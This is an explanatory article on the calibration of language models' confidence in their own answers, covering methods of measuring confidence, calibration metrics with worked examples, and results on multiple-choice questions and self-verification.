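# Calibration of language models' judgments about whether their own answers are correct

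## What does it mean for a model to be calibrated about its own answers?

A large language model, the kind of system behind ChatGPT or Claude, answers questions by producing text, and some of its answers are wrong. Along with each answer, researchers can obtain a *confidence*: a probability that the answer is correct. Calibration is the agreement between these probabilities and the observed frequency of correct answers. Guo, Pleiss and colleagues (2017), in *On Calibration of Modern Neural Networks*, give the usual illustration: if 100 predictions each carry a confidence of 0.8, about 80 of them should turn out right. Perfect calibration means that for every value $p$ between 0 and 1,

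$$\Pr(\text{answer correct} \mid \text{confidence} = p) = p .$$

Calibration is a property of a set of answers, so one wrong answer given with 0.8 confidence doesn't show that a model is miscalibrated. A calibrated model should get about one in five such answers wrong. Calibration also depends on the questions, so the same model can be well calibrated on trivia and badly calibrated on arithmetic.

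Calibration helps people decide when to rely on a model's answer. A hospital might act on a confident automated diagnosis and pass an unconfident one to a doctor, but this works only if the model's confidence matches how often it is right. *Language Models (Mostly) Know What They Know* (Kadavath, Conerly and colleagues, 2022) counts calibration as a component of honesty. But a model could be calibrated without being honest, by merely imitating a calibrated person (Lin, Hilton and Evans, 2022, *Teaching models to express their uncertainty in words*).

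### How a model turns scores into text

A language model works on tokens, which are words or pieces of words. Given some text, it computes a score (a *logit*) for every token in its vocabulary, and the softmax function converts these scores into probabilities that sum to 1. To generate text, a program draws one token from this distribution, appends it, and runs the model again on the longer text. *Speech and Language Processing* (Jurafsky and Martin, 2026), a standard textbook, describes all text generation as this loop.

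The draw usually involves a setting called the temperature, $T$, which divides the scores before the conversion:

$$p_i = \frac{e^{z_i/T}}{\sum_j e^{z_j/T}} .$$

*LLMs as High-Dimensional Nonlinear Autoregressive Models with Attention* (2026) gives an example in which the text so far is "The dog chased" and the three words in the vocabulary have scores of 2.0 for "cat", 1.0 for "ball" and 0.1 for "car". At temperature $T = 1$, their probabilities are 0.659, 0.242 and 0.099. The probability of "cat" rises to about 0.86 at $T = 0.5$ (the paper rounds this up to 0.90) and falls to about 0.50 at $T = 2$. Lower temperatures sharpen the distribution, and higher ones make it more even. In the limit of zero temperature, the program always picks the most probable token, which is called greedy decoding. Greedy decoding may not find the most probable *answer* because, as *The Probabilistic Structure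 of Large Language Models* (2026) notes, it maximises only the probability of the next token.

Temperature is here a setting for sampling. The same formula also serves as a repair for miscalibrated probabilities, which comes up with post-training.

All of this applies to both base models and assistants. A *base model* is trained only to predict text. Developers turn it into an assistant through *post-training*, which is further training on example conversations, on human preferences between answers, or on rewards for answers that someone can check. Hugging Face, a company that hosts openly available models, stresses in *Chat templates* that both kinds of model only continue a sequence of tokens. The difference in use is the text they receive.

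To get an answer from a base model, a user writes text that an answer would naturally continue, such as "Question: What is the capital of France? Answer:". Putting a few solved questions first helps, and this is called few-shot prompting; a prompt without them is zero-shot. A post-trained model normally receives the question inside a *chat template*, a fixed format with special markers that show where the system's instructions end, where the user's message begins and where the assistant's reply should start. The markers differ between models, even between assistants built from the same base.

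The template is formatting, and researchers can leave it out. In *Large Language Models Are Overconfident in Their Own Responses*, Sanz-Guerrero, Mager and von der Wense (2026) run each post-trained model with and without the template, alongside the base model, to separate the effect of the training from the effect of the format.

### Four ways to obtain a confidence

If a model answers "Paris" when asked "What is the capital of France?", the most direct measure of its confidence is the probability it assigned to the tokens of that answer. This works well for multiple-choice questions. If the prompt lists options labeled (A) to (D), the answer is a single token, and its probability is a reasonable candidate for the probability that the answer is right.

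In free text the method fails, because one answer has many wordings. Kuhn, Gal and Farquhar (2023), in *Semantic Uncertainty*, show the trouble with two small distributions over replies to the question about France:

| First case | Probability | Second case | Probability |
|---|---|---|---|
| Paris | 0.5 | Paris | 0.5 |
| Rome | 0.4 | It's Paris | 0.4 |
| London | 0.1 | London | 0.1 |

The string "Paris" has probability 0.5 in both. In the first case that is a fair reflection of real doubt about the city. In the second the model puts 0.9 on Paris, and the two phrasings split it between them. Holtzman, West and colleagues (2021), in *Surface Form Competition*, gave this effect its name; their example is "computer" and "PC", which take probability from each other although either would do. The cure in principle is to add up the probabilities of all strings $s$ that belong to the same meaning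 $c$, given the question $x$:

$$p(c \mid x) = \sum_{s \in c} p(s \mid x), \qquad p(s \mid x) = \prod_i p(s_i \mid s_{<i}, x).$$

Finding the probability a model gives to an answer means adding up the probabilities of all the ways to word it. One could nearly write out this sum by hand for the capital of France, but as Lin and colleagues observe, a claim of any complexity has a vast set of paraphrases with no clear boundary.

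The product on the right also shrinks with every token, which is a second problem. A reply of ten tokens, each with probability 0.9, has a total probability of only 0.35. Researchers often use the geometric mean per token instead, which is 0.9 here, but Kuhn and colleagues say this correction has little theoretical justification. A longer answer is sometimes more uncertain than a short one, but it may also just use more words.

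A second approach is to ask the model afterwards whether an answer is correct. Kadavath and colleagues show the model the question and a proposed answer, offer "True" and "False" as lettered options, and take the probability of the token that stands for "True". They call this number *P(True)*. Because this turns a free-text answer into a multiple-choice question, probability is no longer split between different wordings of the same answer, and "Paris" and "It's Paris" can both score close to 1. Different correct answers to one question can also all score close to 1. Lin and colleagues give the example of naming any prime number below 208, where dozens of answers are right and each may have a small token probability. The proposed answer doesn't have to come from the model, so the method lets researchers compare a model's judgment of its own answers with its judgment of other people's.

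The third way, *stated confidence* (many papers say "verbalized"), is to have the model write its confidence as a percentage or a phrase. This doesn't require access to the model's internal probabilities, so anyone with a chat window can do it, and it's the form in which an ordinary user would see the model's confidence. But the model samples the tokens "90%" the same way it samples the answer "Paris", and nothing in the sampling process makes the stated number match the probability of "Paris".

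When a model expresses its confidence in phrases, someone has to decide what number each phrase stands for. Sanz-Guerrero and colleagues use seven phrases, from "very low" to "very high", and space them evenly from 0 to 1, so "very high" counts as certainty. Lin and colleagues use five words and assign each the midpoint of a fifth of the scale, so their top word counts as 0.9. A model that used the top word for answers that were right 90% of the time would look perfectly calibrated on the second scale and overconfident on the first.

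The last way is to ask the same question many times and see how far the replies agree. In *Trained on Tokens, Calibrated on Concepts*, Nakkiran, Bradley and colleagues (2025) sample replies at temperature 1, use another language model to reduce each one to a short standard answer, and count how often each answer appears. If 14 of 20 replies reduce to Paris, four to Rome and two to Berlin, the model's answer is Paris and its *semantic confidence* is 0.7. This fraction estimates the total probability of all the ways the model could phrase that answer, which are too many to list.

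This confidence depends on the sampling temperature. At $T = 1$, the replies follow the model's own distribution. Under greedy decoding, all 20 replies would be identical, so every answer, right or wrong, would get a confidence of 1.

The weak points of this method are the computation it requires and the grouping step. Kuhn and colleagues found that fewer than 20 samples are often enough. They treat two replies as equivalent if each implies the other in the context of the question, and they use a smaller model trained to recognise implication to check this. When they labelled 300 replies by hand, that model's groupings were right 92.7% of the time on one set of questions and 95.5% on another. Their own measure, *semantic entropy*, is closely related to semantic confidence. It measures how widely the probability spreads over meanings, and is 0.94 in the first of the two cases above and 0.33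 in the second. It can be used to rank answers, but it isn't a probability of being right, so the question of calibration doesn't apply to it directly.

For the same reply, a researcher might find a token probability of 0.5, a P(True) of 0.97, a written confidence of 95% and an agreement of 0.9. A claim that a model is calibrated is therefore incomplete unless the writer specifies which of these numbers it refers to.

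### Scoring the confidence

Suppose a researcher has $n$ answers, each with a confidence $p_i$ and an outcome $c_i$, which is 1 if the answer was right and 0 if it was wrong. For example, let $n = 20$. Ten answers have a confidence of 0.9, and seven of those are right. The other ten have a confidence of 0.6, and six are right.

A *reliability diagram* plots such data. The answers are sorted into bins by confidence, and each bin's share of right answers is plotted against its average confidence. A perfectly calibrated model's points lie on the diagonal, and points below it indicate overconfidence. The example has one point on the diagonal, at 0.6, and one well below it, with a confidence of 0.9 and an accuracy of 0.7. The diagram doesn't show how many answers each point represents, a limitation Guo and colleagues mention, so a point far from the diagonal may be based on only a handful of answers.

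*Expected calibration error* (ECE) condenses the diagram into one number. It is the average vertical distance from the diagonal, with each bin weighted by its share of the answers:

$$\text{ECE} = \sum_{m=1}^{M} \frac{|B_m|}{n}\,\bigl|\text{acc}(B_m) - \text{conf}(B_m)\bigr| ,$$

where $\text{acc}(B_m)$ is the share of right answers in bin $m$ and $\text{conf}(B_m)$ the average confidence there. In the example half the answers are off by 0.2 and half by nothing, so the ECE is 0.10.

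The *Brier score* needs no bins. It is the mean squared difference between confidence and outcome:

$$\text{Brier} = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}(p_i - c_i)^2 .$$

Lower Brier scores are better, and a confidence of 0.5 on every answer scores 0.25. The twenty answers score 0.245, which is barely better. The Brier score is a proper scoring rule, meaning that reporting the true probability gives the best expected score, so it is useful for training.

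Neither number isolates the ability to tell right answers from wrong ones, which is called *discrimination*. The usual measure is *AUROC*, the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve. It is easier to understand as a contest between pairs: pick one right answer and one wrong answer at random, and AUROC is the probability that the right one has the higher confidence, with ties counting half. With $n_+$ right and $n_-$ wrong answers,

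$$\text{AUROC} = \frac{1}{n_+ n_-}\sum_{i:\,c_i=1}\;\sum_{j:\,c_j=0}\Bigl(\mathbf{1}[p_i > p_j] + \tfrac12\,\mathbf{1}[p_i = p_j]\Bigr).$$

A score of 0.5 is chance level, and 1 is perfect separation. The example has 13 right and 7 wrong answers, which make 91 pairs of one right and one wrong answer. The right answer has the higher confidence in 28 pairs, the wrong answer has it in 18, and the other 45 are ties. Counting each tie as half gives 50.5 out of 91, or about 0.55.

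Suppose the same twenty answers all get a confidence of 0.65. Thirteen of the twenty, or 65%, are right, so the ECE falls to 0. The Brier score improves to 0.2275, but AUROC drops to 0.5 because every pair is a tie. The confidence is now perfectly calibrated by the definition at the start of this section, but it's useless for deciding which answers to trust because it's the same for all of them.

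A model can also be poorly calibrated even if its confidence scores perfectly separate right answers from wrong ones. If it gives every right answer a score of 0.2 and every wrong answer 0.1, a threshold of 0.15 will catch every error. But if the model were calibrated, only 20% of the answers scored 0.2 would be right, and here all of them are.

| Confidence given to the same twenty answers | ECE | Brier score | AUROC |
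|---|---|---|---|
| 0.9 for ten (seven right), 0.6 for ten (six right) | 0.10 | 0.245 | 0.55 |
| 0.65 for all | 0 | 0.2275 | 0.5 |
| 0.2 for right answers, 0.1 for wrong ones | 0.555 | 0.4195 | 1 |

The uninformative 0.65 gets a better (lower) Brier score than the original numbers, even though those contained some information. The score has three parts. The first is 0.2275, the score anyone gets by always stating the overall accuracy. The second is the squared calibration gap, averaged over answers, which adds 0.02 because the stated confidence is off by 0.2 for half of them. The third is a reduction for sorting answers into groups of different accuracy, which is only 0.0025 here because the groups are close, at 70% and 60%. The total for the original confidences is 0.245, which is above 0.2275 because overconfidence raised the score more than sorting lowered it.

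### Why figures from different papers often do not compare

A published ECE depends on choices that readers can't see from the number alone, including how the answers were binned. If eight of the ten answers at 0.6 in the example were right, the model would be underconfident by 0.2 on those answers and overconfident by 0.2 on the other ten. With ten bins of equal width, the ECE would be 0.20. With two bins split at 0.5, all twenty answers would fall in the same bin, where average confidence and accuracy are both 0.75, so the ECE would be 0. *Measuring Calibration in Deep Learning* (Nixon, Dusenberry and colleagues, 2019) describes this kind of cancellation.

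They also found, with image classifiers, that the choice of measure drastically changed which method of repairing calibration ranked best. The rankings also depended on the number of bins. As they varied it from 10 to 50, the rankings had an average correlation of only 0.37 with equal-width bins, and 0.59 with bins that each held the same number of predictions. Part of the reason is that confidences tend to cluster near 1, so one or two of the equal-width bins determine most of the score.

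Sample size also affects ECE. The formula takes absolute values, so chance deviations add up instead of cancelling. *Mitigating Bias in Calibration Error Estimation* (2020) reports that the resulting bias is worst for perfectly calibrated models, and *V-ECE* (2026) also reports that the usual estimate is positive even for them. In the twenty-answer example, a perfectly calibrated model that gave ten answers at 0.9 and ten at 0.6 would have an average ECE of about 0.095 by chance, so the observed 0.10 is hardly evidence of miscalibration. With a thousand answers in each group, chance would account for only about 0.01. *Revisiting the Calibration of Modern Neural Networks* (2021) adds that the bias depends on a model's accuracy, which complicates comparisons between strong and weak models.

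A model's calibration error also depends on which probabilities we score. On a question with four options, a model assigns four probabilities, and we can score only the highest or all of them. Suppose that on every question a model puts 0.7 on one option and 0.1 on each of the others, and that its top option is right 60% of the time. This model's ECE is 0.10 if we score only the top option, but 0.05 if we score all four, because three quarters of the scored probabilities are then small ones that are only slightly off.

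The main papers on language models compute ECE differently. Kadavath and colleagues use only the top option, in ten bins with equal numbers of predictions, although they draw their calibration charts from all options. Sanz-Guerrero and colleagues use ten bins of equal width and score all four options. Nakkiran and colleagues use a smoothed variant of ECE on semantic confidence. Comparing an ECE of 0.05 in one of these papers with 0.08 in another therefore tells a reader almost nothing about which model is better calibrated.

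Brier scores don't require bins, but they still depend on which predictions are scored. A model that guesses by putting 0.25 on each of four options gets 0.1875 when the score is averaged over all four, while a model that guesses by answering 0.5 to every true-or-false question gets 0.25. Comparisons are much more reliable within one paper, between models that answered the same questions under the same scoring.

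## How calibrated are models when they choose from listed options?

Early language models were badly calibrated on multiple-choice questions. Jiang, Araki and colleagues (2020), in *How Can We Know When Language Models Know?*, tested T5, BART and GPT-2 on questions about science, social situations and short reading passages. Each prompt listed the options with letters, but the confidence in an answer $a$ came from the probability of its full text, as a share of the total for all the options:

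$$\text{confidence}(a) = \frac{p(a \mid x)}{\sum_{a'} p(a' \mid x)} ,$$

where $x$ is the prompt and the sum runs over the listed options.

Calculated over every option, the ECE was 0.231 for T5, 0.225 for BART and 0.244 for GPT-2. T5's results on MMLU, a benchmark of four-option exam questions in 57 subjects, show how poor this calibration is. T5 got 27% of the questions right, which is close to chance, and had an ECE of 0.248. A model that guessed at random would have an ECE of 0 if it put 0.25 on each option, and 0.375 if it was completely certain of every guess. T5's ECE was about two-thirds of the higher figure.

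Training on question answering helped accuracy more than calibration. UnifiedQA, a version of T5 fine-tuned on a range of question-answering datasets, got 44% of the MMLU questions right, but its ECE on them was still 0.222. On a question about which process produces oxygen and sugar, it put nearly all its probability on respiration and none on photosynthesis.

Part of the miscalibration came from how the options were worded. In one question, the correct option, "devoted", had a probability of 0.04, while the paraphrase "dedicated" had 0.94. But when Jiang and colleagues added up the probabilities of five machine-generated paraphrases of each option, the ECE of a further-tuned UnifiedQA on MMLU only fell from 0.144 to 0.122. Flattening the probabilities with a temperature fitted on other questions brought it down to 0.075. Extreme confidence was apparently a bigger problem than probability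 being split among paraphrases, though five paraphrases can't cover every possible wording.

### One letter per answer

Kadavath and colleagues, who worked at Anthropic, the company that develops Claude, got much better results in July 2022. They tested base models with 800 million to 52 billion parameters (the numbers that training adjusts). The questions came from MMLU, from all the multiple-choice tasks in BIG-Bench, a large and varied collection of tests, and from three smaller benchmarks: TruthfulQA, which targets popular misconceptions, QuALITY, which tests reading of long passages, and LogiQA, which tests logical reasoning. A question about France would look like this in their format:

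```
Question: What is the capital of France?
Choices:
 (A) Rome
 (B) Paris
 (C) London
Answer:
```

If Paris is option (B), the model's confidence in Paris is the probability that it continues with the label (B). In this format, the largest models were well calibrated on all five benchmarks, including LogiQA, which was difficult for them.

The format helps because the model sees every option before it chooses, and because each answer is a single token, which avoids free text's problems with wording and length. The same models were less well calibrated with BIG-Bench's default format, which also lists the options, but without letters, and requires the model to write out its answer in full.

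The letters may not account for all of the improvement since 2020, because the models had changed too. Anthropic's largest model had almost five times as many parameters as the largest T5, and among the Anthropic models, calibration improved with size in almost all cases. Jiang and colleagues had seen the same trend on a smaller scale, with T5's ECE falling from 0.231 at 3 billion parameters to 0.206 at 11 billion.

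Calibration also improved when the prompt included five solved questions, although it was usually good without them. The solved questions came from the same benchmark as the test question and, for BIG-Bench, from the same task, so they were representative of what the model was tested on.

Although larger models are both more accurate and better calibrated, Kadavath and colleagues found no noticeable correlation between a given model's accuracy and its calibration error across the BIG-Bench tasks, with accuracy rescaled so that guessing counts as 0. This is possible because even a model that only guesses can be perfectly calibrated. Calibration was still fairly bad on some tasks with many questions, so the good overall result for BIG-Bench doesn't guarantee a good result on any particular task.

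### "None of the above"

A model can make a calibrated choice from a list just by comparing the options. For example, it can give Paris a probability of 0.9 because it rates Paris far above Rome and London. To test whether models could also judge each option's correctness independently of the others, Kadavath and colleagues replaced the last option of each question with "none of the above". On MMLU, "none of the above" is then the right answer whenever (D) was originally right, which is about a quarter of the time.

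When "none of the above" was one of the options, accuracy fell sharply, and calibration on that option was much worse. Even the 52B model chose it too rarely. Neither five nor twenty solved examples fixed this, although "none of the above" should have been the right answer in about five of the twenty.

"None of the above" might be hard for models to score because of how the softmax function turns scores into probabilities. The function depends only on differences between scores, so adding the same amount to every option's score leaves the probabilities unchanged. If each letter's score simply reflects how plausible its option is, the model can rank Paris above Rome without determining whether Paris is right. "None of the above" has no plausibility of its own, so the model has to judge each of the other options and give it a high score when they are all poor. This suggests that comparing options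 is easier than judging one answer alone.

Another possible explanation is the option's position. *Benchmarking the Pedagogical Knowledge of Large Language Models* (2025) found that some models avoid option D whatever it contains. Position can't fully explain the poor calibration here, because Kadavath and colleagues found that calibration was much worse when (D) was "none of the above" than when it was the ordinary MMLU option. A model might also be reluctant to choose the phrase "none of the above" itself.

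Newer models have the same weakness. *None of the Above, Less of the Right* (Tam, Wu and colleagues, 2025) tested 28 models on MMLU questions in which "none of the above" replaced one of the options, excluding questions where this would make no sense. The models reasoned step by step before answering. Accuracy fell by roughly 30–50% when the phrase replaced the right answer (DeepSeek-V3, for example, went from 90.8% to 65.7%), but stayed close to normal when it replaced a wrong one. The loss was relatively small in mathematics, where a model can calculate the answer and find that it isn't listed, and large in subjects such as business ethics. This fits the idea that models rely on comparing the options when they can't derive an answer independently.

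Other results in the same paper suggest that models tend to avoid options like "none of the above". Llama 3 8B got 32% of these questions right when the option read "None of the above", but only 13% when it read "Answer not found". Both phrases require the same judgment of the other options, so a difference that large must come from the wording. Further training on such questions raised the model's accuracy from 28.5% to 57.7% when "none of the above" was the right answer, but lowered it from 64.1% to 54.7% when another option was right. Part of the gain therefore came from choosing the phrase more often.

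When "none of the above" was the right answer, GPT-4o mini got fewer than half of the questions right, but its confidence, measured as the probability of the chosen letter, was only 0.03 lower on average.

### One proposed answer at a time

Kadavath and colleagues also asked models to judge single answers directly. From each multiple-choice question, they took the right answer and one randomly chosen wrong answer, both written by people, and measured P(True) for each separately. On BIG-Bench, the 52B model was very well calibrated except at probabilities near 0 and 1, where it was overconfident, meaning it was wrong more often than those probabilities implied.

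So a large model can judge one answer at a time, which weakens but does not overturn the conclusion from the "none of the above" test. A wrong answer picked at random may be easy to reject, whereas "none of the above" requires the model to reject every option, including the most tempting one. Models are also better at judging human-written answers than their own.

A more recent comparison partly supports the lesson. Sanz-Guerrero and colleagues had six base models from 2024 and 2025 judge each of the four options of MMLU questions separately, so one in four proposed answers was right. The models' ECE ranged from 0.02 to 0.19, compared with 0.04 to 0.10 when they chose among the four options. Four of the six had better Brier scores when choosing. The largest, Llama 3.1 70B, had a better Brier score when judging options separately (0.099 versus 0.123).

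Gemma 3 4B's ECE of 0.021, the lowest in that comparison, is misleading because the model's confidence was almost useless for identifying the right option. Its Brier score of 0.188 is about what a model gets by assigning a probability of 0.25 to every option.

### Do the good results hold for newer base models?

On ordinary multiple-choice questions, newer open models are at least as impressive as the 2022 ones. *Mind the Gap* (2025) measured ECE on MMLU without solved examples, scoring each model's top option:

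| Model | Accuracy | ECE |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 63.9% | 0.005 |
| Llama 3.1 70B | 76.6% | 0.012 |
| Gemma 3 4B | 58.0% | 0.017 |
| Gemma 3 12B | 71.3% | 0.009 |
| Qwen 2.5 7B | 71.0% | 0.031 |
| Qwen 2.5 72B | 83.2% | 0.007 |

Calibration does not improve steadily with model size in the table. Llama 3.1 8B has a lower ECE than the 70B version, though the difference is small and may not be meaningful. The paper covers models up to 72 billion parameters, and developers of closed models don't provide the probabilities this test needs, so the results don't show whether the largest current systems were equally well calibrated before post-training.

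The low ECE figures also depend on how the space before the answer letter is handled. Many models have one token for "B" and another for "B" with a space in front of it. After a prompt that ends in "Answer:", models usually continue with the token that includes the space, and the table uses that token's probability. Some researchers instead put the space in the prompt and read the probability of the bare letter, which raises the ECE of Llama 3.1 8B from 0.005 to 0.026 and that of Gemma 3 4B from 0.017 to 0.074.

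Other changes to the prompt also affect calibration. For Llama 3.1 8B, numbering the options instead of lettering them gave an ECE of 0.019. Putting the options before the question gave an ECE of 0.027 and cut accuracy from 64% to 48%. As in 2022, adding five solved examples helped slightly, lowering the ECE to 0.004. Having the model reason step by step before answering raised accuracy to 70% but also the ECE, to 0.038. A plausible reason is that the final letter mostly copies the conclusion of the reasoning, so its probability is high whether the conclusion is right or wrong.

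Calibration may also depend on subject matter. Luo, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Your Pre-trained LLM is Secretly an Unsupervised Confidence Calibrator*, tested base models on MedMCQA, a medical multiple-choice dataset. The ECE was 0.044 for Gemma 3 12B and 0.070 for Qwen 2.5 7B, in both cases more than twice the figure in the table above.

Some of that gap may come from the prompts, since even on MMLU two papers can give very different ECEs for the same model. Sanz-Guerrero and colleagues report an ECE of 0.066 for the base version of Llama 3.1 8B, while *Mind the Gap* reports 0.005. Sanz-Guerrero's team scored all four options, which usually lowers the ECE, so their higher figure probably comes from the prompt or the choice of token. The claim that base models are well calibrated on multiple-choice questions is best read as meaning that they can be well calibrated in a favourable format.

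### The order of the options

Shuffling the options barely changed the ECE of Llama 3.1 8B, which averaged 0.006 over different orders. But ECE averages over thousands of questions, so it can stay the same while individual answers change. If a model favours (A), its confidence is too high when it picks (A) and too low when it picks another option, and these errors can cancel within a bin.

Li, Li and colleagues (2026), in *On the Position Bias of Large Language Models*, measured how much the position of the right answer affects accuracy in post-trained models. They put the right answer to every MMLU question in each of the four positions in turn. When models answered directly, accuracy in the best and worst positions differed by 15.3 percentage points for the small Qwen3-1.7B, 8.1 for DeepSeek-V4 and 3.6 for GPT-5.2. Step-by-step reasoning reduced the gap for most models. Adding five solved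 examples to the prompt widened it for some models, to 56.9 points for Qwen3-1.7B, possibly because the right answers in the examples were unevenly spread over the letters. Solved examples can therefore introduce bias, even though they improved calibration in Kadavath and colleagues' experiments.

Comparing options in a long list has its own weakness, because the order of options that should be irrelevant can change the model's answer. *Consider, Then Choose* (2026) used questions with 20 options, most of which got almost no probability when the model judged them one at a time. Shuffling all the options changed 17.8% of Qwen3-8B's answers and 11.0% of Gemma 4 12B's. Moving only the options that the models had ruled out, while the serious candidates kept their positions and letters, still changed 15.3% and 6.0%, respectively.

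A model whose answer depends on the order of the options is often wrong, so its confidence should be low. *From Hidden States to Stated Confidence* (2026) tested this using the confidence a reasoning model wrote out. On questions where reordering the options changed its usual answer, the model was right about 44% of the time, but its stated confidence was about 85%.

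## How well do models judge answers they wrote themselves?

Unlike multiple-choice questions, most questions people ask a language model don't come with candidate answers, so the model has to write an answer before anyone can judge it. Kadavath and colleagues sampled answers from a model and then measured the P(True) that the same model assigned to them.

### The P(True) procedure

The researchers first give a base model a question and sample one answer at temperature 1. They then put the question and the answer into a new prompt:

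```
Question: What is the capital of Australia?
Proposed Answer: Sydney
Is the proposed answer:
 (A) True
 (B) False
The proposed answer is:
```

The researchers measure the probability that the model assigns to each of the two labels as the next piece of text, and P(True) is the probability of (A). The prompt doesn't identify "Sydney" as the model's own answer. The section on ownership bias covers the effect of adding that information.

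Kadavath and colleagues applied this to five tasks. Three have short answers: TriviaQA (trivia questions), Lambada (supplying a missing word in a passage) and arithmetic. The other two, GSM8K (school mathematics problems that take several steps) and HumanEval (writing working Python functions), require long answers, so the model judges a whole written solution.

The 52B model could tell many of its right answers from its wrong ones. Answers with a P(True) above 0.5 were far more likely to be correct than its answers overall. P(True) was reasonably well calibrated when the prompt included 20 solved examples of the judging task.

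Those examples came from the same test, so the model had seen what the questions looked like before it judged any answers. The study also covered few tasks and almost only base models. Some of the smaller models' good scores are trivial, because these models got nearly every problem wrong on the harder tasks and could score well by giving every answer a P(True) near 0.

### Why a model's own answers are hard to judge

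Kadavath and colleagues suggest that a model's own wrong answers are harder for it to reject than wrong options written by people, because it rarely samples an answer that it finds implausible. For a question about the third president of the United States, a person might include Barack Obama as a wrong option, which a model can easily reject. The model's own wrong answers are more likely to be names like James Monroe, which lie nearer its boundary between plausible and implausible. They add that models may simply be overconfident about their own samples.

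One piece of evidence they give is that without examples from the task, P(True) was poorly calibrated and typically close to 0.5. This is weak support because the prompt in these runs still contained six hand-written examples, three labelled true and three false, which could by themselves move an unsure model's P(True) towards 0.5. The 52B model's P(True) also still separated right answers from wrong ones quite noticeably, so the model can't have treated all the answers alike.

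They also had models of each size judge samples from models of every other size. Samples from smaller models were always easier to classify, whichever model was judging, so the smallest model found its own answers easier to judge than the largest model's. We'd expect the opposite if answers were hard to judge mainly because they were the judge's own. The result fits better with the simpler explanation that stronger models make subtler mistakes.

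*Verification Mirage* (2026) tested whether models have particular trouble spotting their own errors. Six models each judged the wrong answers that all six had given to questions about medical images. Some judges were more lenient than others, and some models' errors were harder for every judge to spot, so the paper adjusted for both. Every judge was still more likely to accept its own errors than those of the other models.

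The boundary explanation also predicts that a judge will overlook errors made by models that resemble it. *When Does Verification Pay Off?* (2025) found that, among 12 post-trained models, the more similar two models' solutions tended to be, the more often one accepted the other's wrong solutions.

A model may miss errors in its own answers because they are generally hard to find, rather than because it is bad at judging its own work. *Hard2Verify* (2025) tested GPT-5, Gemini 2.5 Pro and Claude Sonnet 4 on difficult mathematics. Gemini had the most trouble finding errors in its own solutions, which the paper links to earlier findings that models struggle to correct themselves. But GPT-5 also had the most trouble finding errors in Gemini's solutions. All three models most easily caught errors by Claude Sonnet 4, the weakest of them, which agrees with the results from 2022.

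### What examples and extra samples add

Adding more solved examples to the prompt improved calibration much more than AUROC. This may be because the examples show the model how often proposed answers on the task are right. Suppose few answers are right, and a model gives its right answers a P(True) of 0.6 and its wrong ones 0.4. If the examples lead it to divide the odds of "True" by nine for every answer, these probabilities become 0.14 and 0.07. They are now much closer to the real success rate, but right answers still rank above wrong ones, so AUROC is unchanged.

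Models judge an answer better when they also see other answers they sampled for the same question. Kadavath and colleagues sampled five answers to a question, listed all five in the prompt as "brainstormed ideas", and asked the model whether one of them was true. In their example, the ideas for the third US president are James Monroe, Thomas Jefferson (twice), John Adams and George Washington, and the model has to judge James Monroe. The list gives the model better candidates to compare with Monroe and shows which answer came up most often.

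Adding the five samples significantly improved performance on all the short-answer tasks. Combining them with 20 solved examples gave the best Brier score on every task. The extra samples helped less on GSM8K and HumanEval, where 20 solved examples also seemed to work less well for picking out right answers than the fixed prompt with six short examples.

Comparing samples may help less with long solutions because agreement is harder to see when two correct programs can differ in almost every line. Kadavath and colleagues found that larger models solved harder HumanEval problems, but often in several different ways. When the researchers used the diversity of a model's samples to predict whether it could solve a problem, the predictions became less accurate as models grew.

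If the benefit comes largely from agreement, a researcher could count matching answers and skip the model's judgment. Voss (2026), in *Calibrated Confidence Estimation for Tabular Question Answering*, compared the two approaches on TableBench, a set of difficult questions about tables. Asking the model whether its answer was correct gave AUROCs of 0.62 for Llama 3.3 70B, 0.70 for GPT-4o mini and 0.42 for Gemini 2.5 Flash. Using the share of five sampled answers that agreed gave 0.85, 0.83 and 0.81, respectively. Gemini's 0.42 is below chance, so its wrong answers tended to get higher confidence than its right ones.

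The comparison somewhat favours agreement, because the agreement score applies to the most common of five answers. For Llama, this answer was right 43% of the time, compared with 33% for the single answer it judged. Still, the gap in AUROC is large, which is a problem for anyone who wants to use P(True) on questions like these.

Alternatives can also correct a tendency to say yes. *Self-Calibrating Language Models via Test-Time Discriminative Distillation* (2026) argues that models tend to affirm whatever answer they are shown, which inflates P(True) for right and wrong answers alike. Its remedy is to measure P(True) for an answer $a$ and for $K$ competing answers $d_1, \ldots, d_K$, and then to divide confidence among them:

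$$\text{NormP}_{\text{True}}(a) = \frac{e^{P_{\text{True}}(a)/\tau}}{e^{P_{\text{True}}(a)/\tau} + \sum_{k=1}^{K} e^{P_{\text{True}}(d_k)/\tau}} .$$

The setting $\tau$ determines how much small differences in confidence count. If a model gives Jefferson 0.95 and Monroe 0.90, then with $\tau = 0.1$ these become 0.62 and 0.38. This undoes the general inflation of confidence but assumes that only one answer can be right. On a question with several right answers, it would wrongly lower the confidence of correct ones.

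### Does judging improve faster than answering?

Kadavath and colleagues compared each model's overall accuracy with its accuracy on answers whose P(True) was above 0.5. Accuracy on those answers was substantially higher, and the difference grew with model size. They concluded that verification improves faster than generation, at least in this setting.

The growing difference doesn't establish this, because the difference depends on how often the model answers correctly. For example, a judge whose ability never changes might always accept 80% of right answers and 20% of wrong ones.

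| Overall accuracy | Accuracy among accepted answers | Difference |
|---|---|---|
| 5% | 17% | 12 points |
| 30% | 63% | 33 points |
| 60% | 86% | 26 points |
| 90% | 97% | 7 points |

As accuracy rises from 5% to 30%, the difference nearly triples even though the judging doesn't improve. It shrinks again at high accuracy, because a model that is nearly always right has few errors to filter out.

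AUROC is better evidence, since it doesn't change just because a model gets more questions right. When models judged each other's samples, AUROC rose with the size of the judge. It also rose with size when each model judged its own answers, even though larger models wrote more sophisticated answers, which were harder to judge. Judging therefore improved with size, but it is less clear whether it improved faster than answering, because there is no common scale for the two abilities.

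Later evidence is mixed. Song, Zhang and colleagues (2024), in another paper called *Mind the Gap*, measured how much models gain from using their own verdicts to improve their answers. The smallest models gained nothing with nearly every method of judging. With some methods, the relative gain grew steadily with pretraining compute, but the absolute gain showed no such trend. Medium-sized and large models always gained when they reasoned step by step before judging, but some medium-sized models gained nothing from multiple-choice verdicts, which are closer to P(True).

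*SELF-[IN]CORRECT* (2024) showed models several of their own answers together and asked them to pick the best, which they struggled to do, according to the paper's title. *Also Small Models Can Reasonably Self-Evaluate Their Confidence* (2026) tested GPT-4.1 and four open models on three sets of questions, and found no systematic relation between a model's size and how well its confidence ranked its answers. It compared the best method for each model, so P(True) alone could still improve with size.

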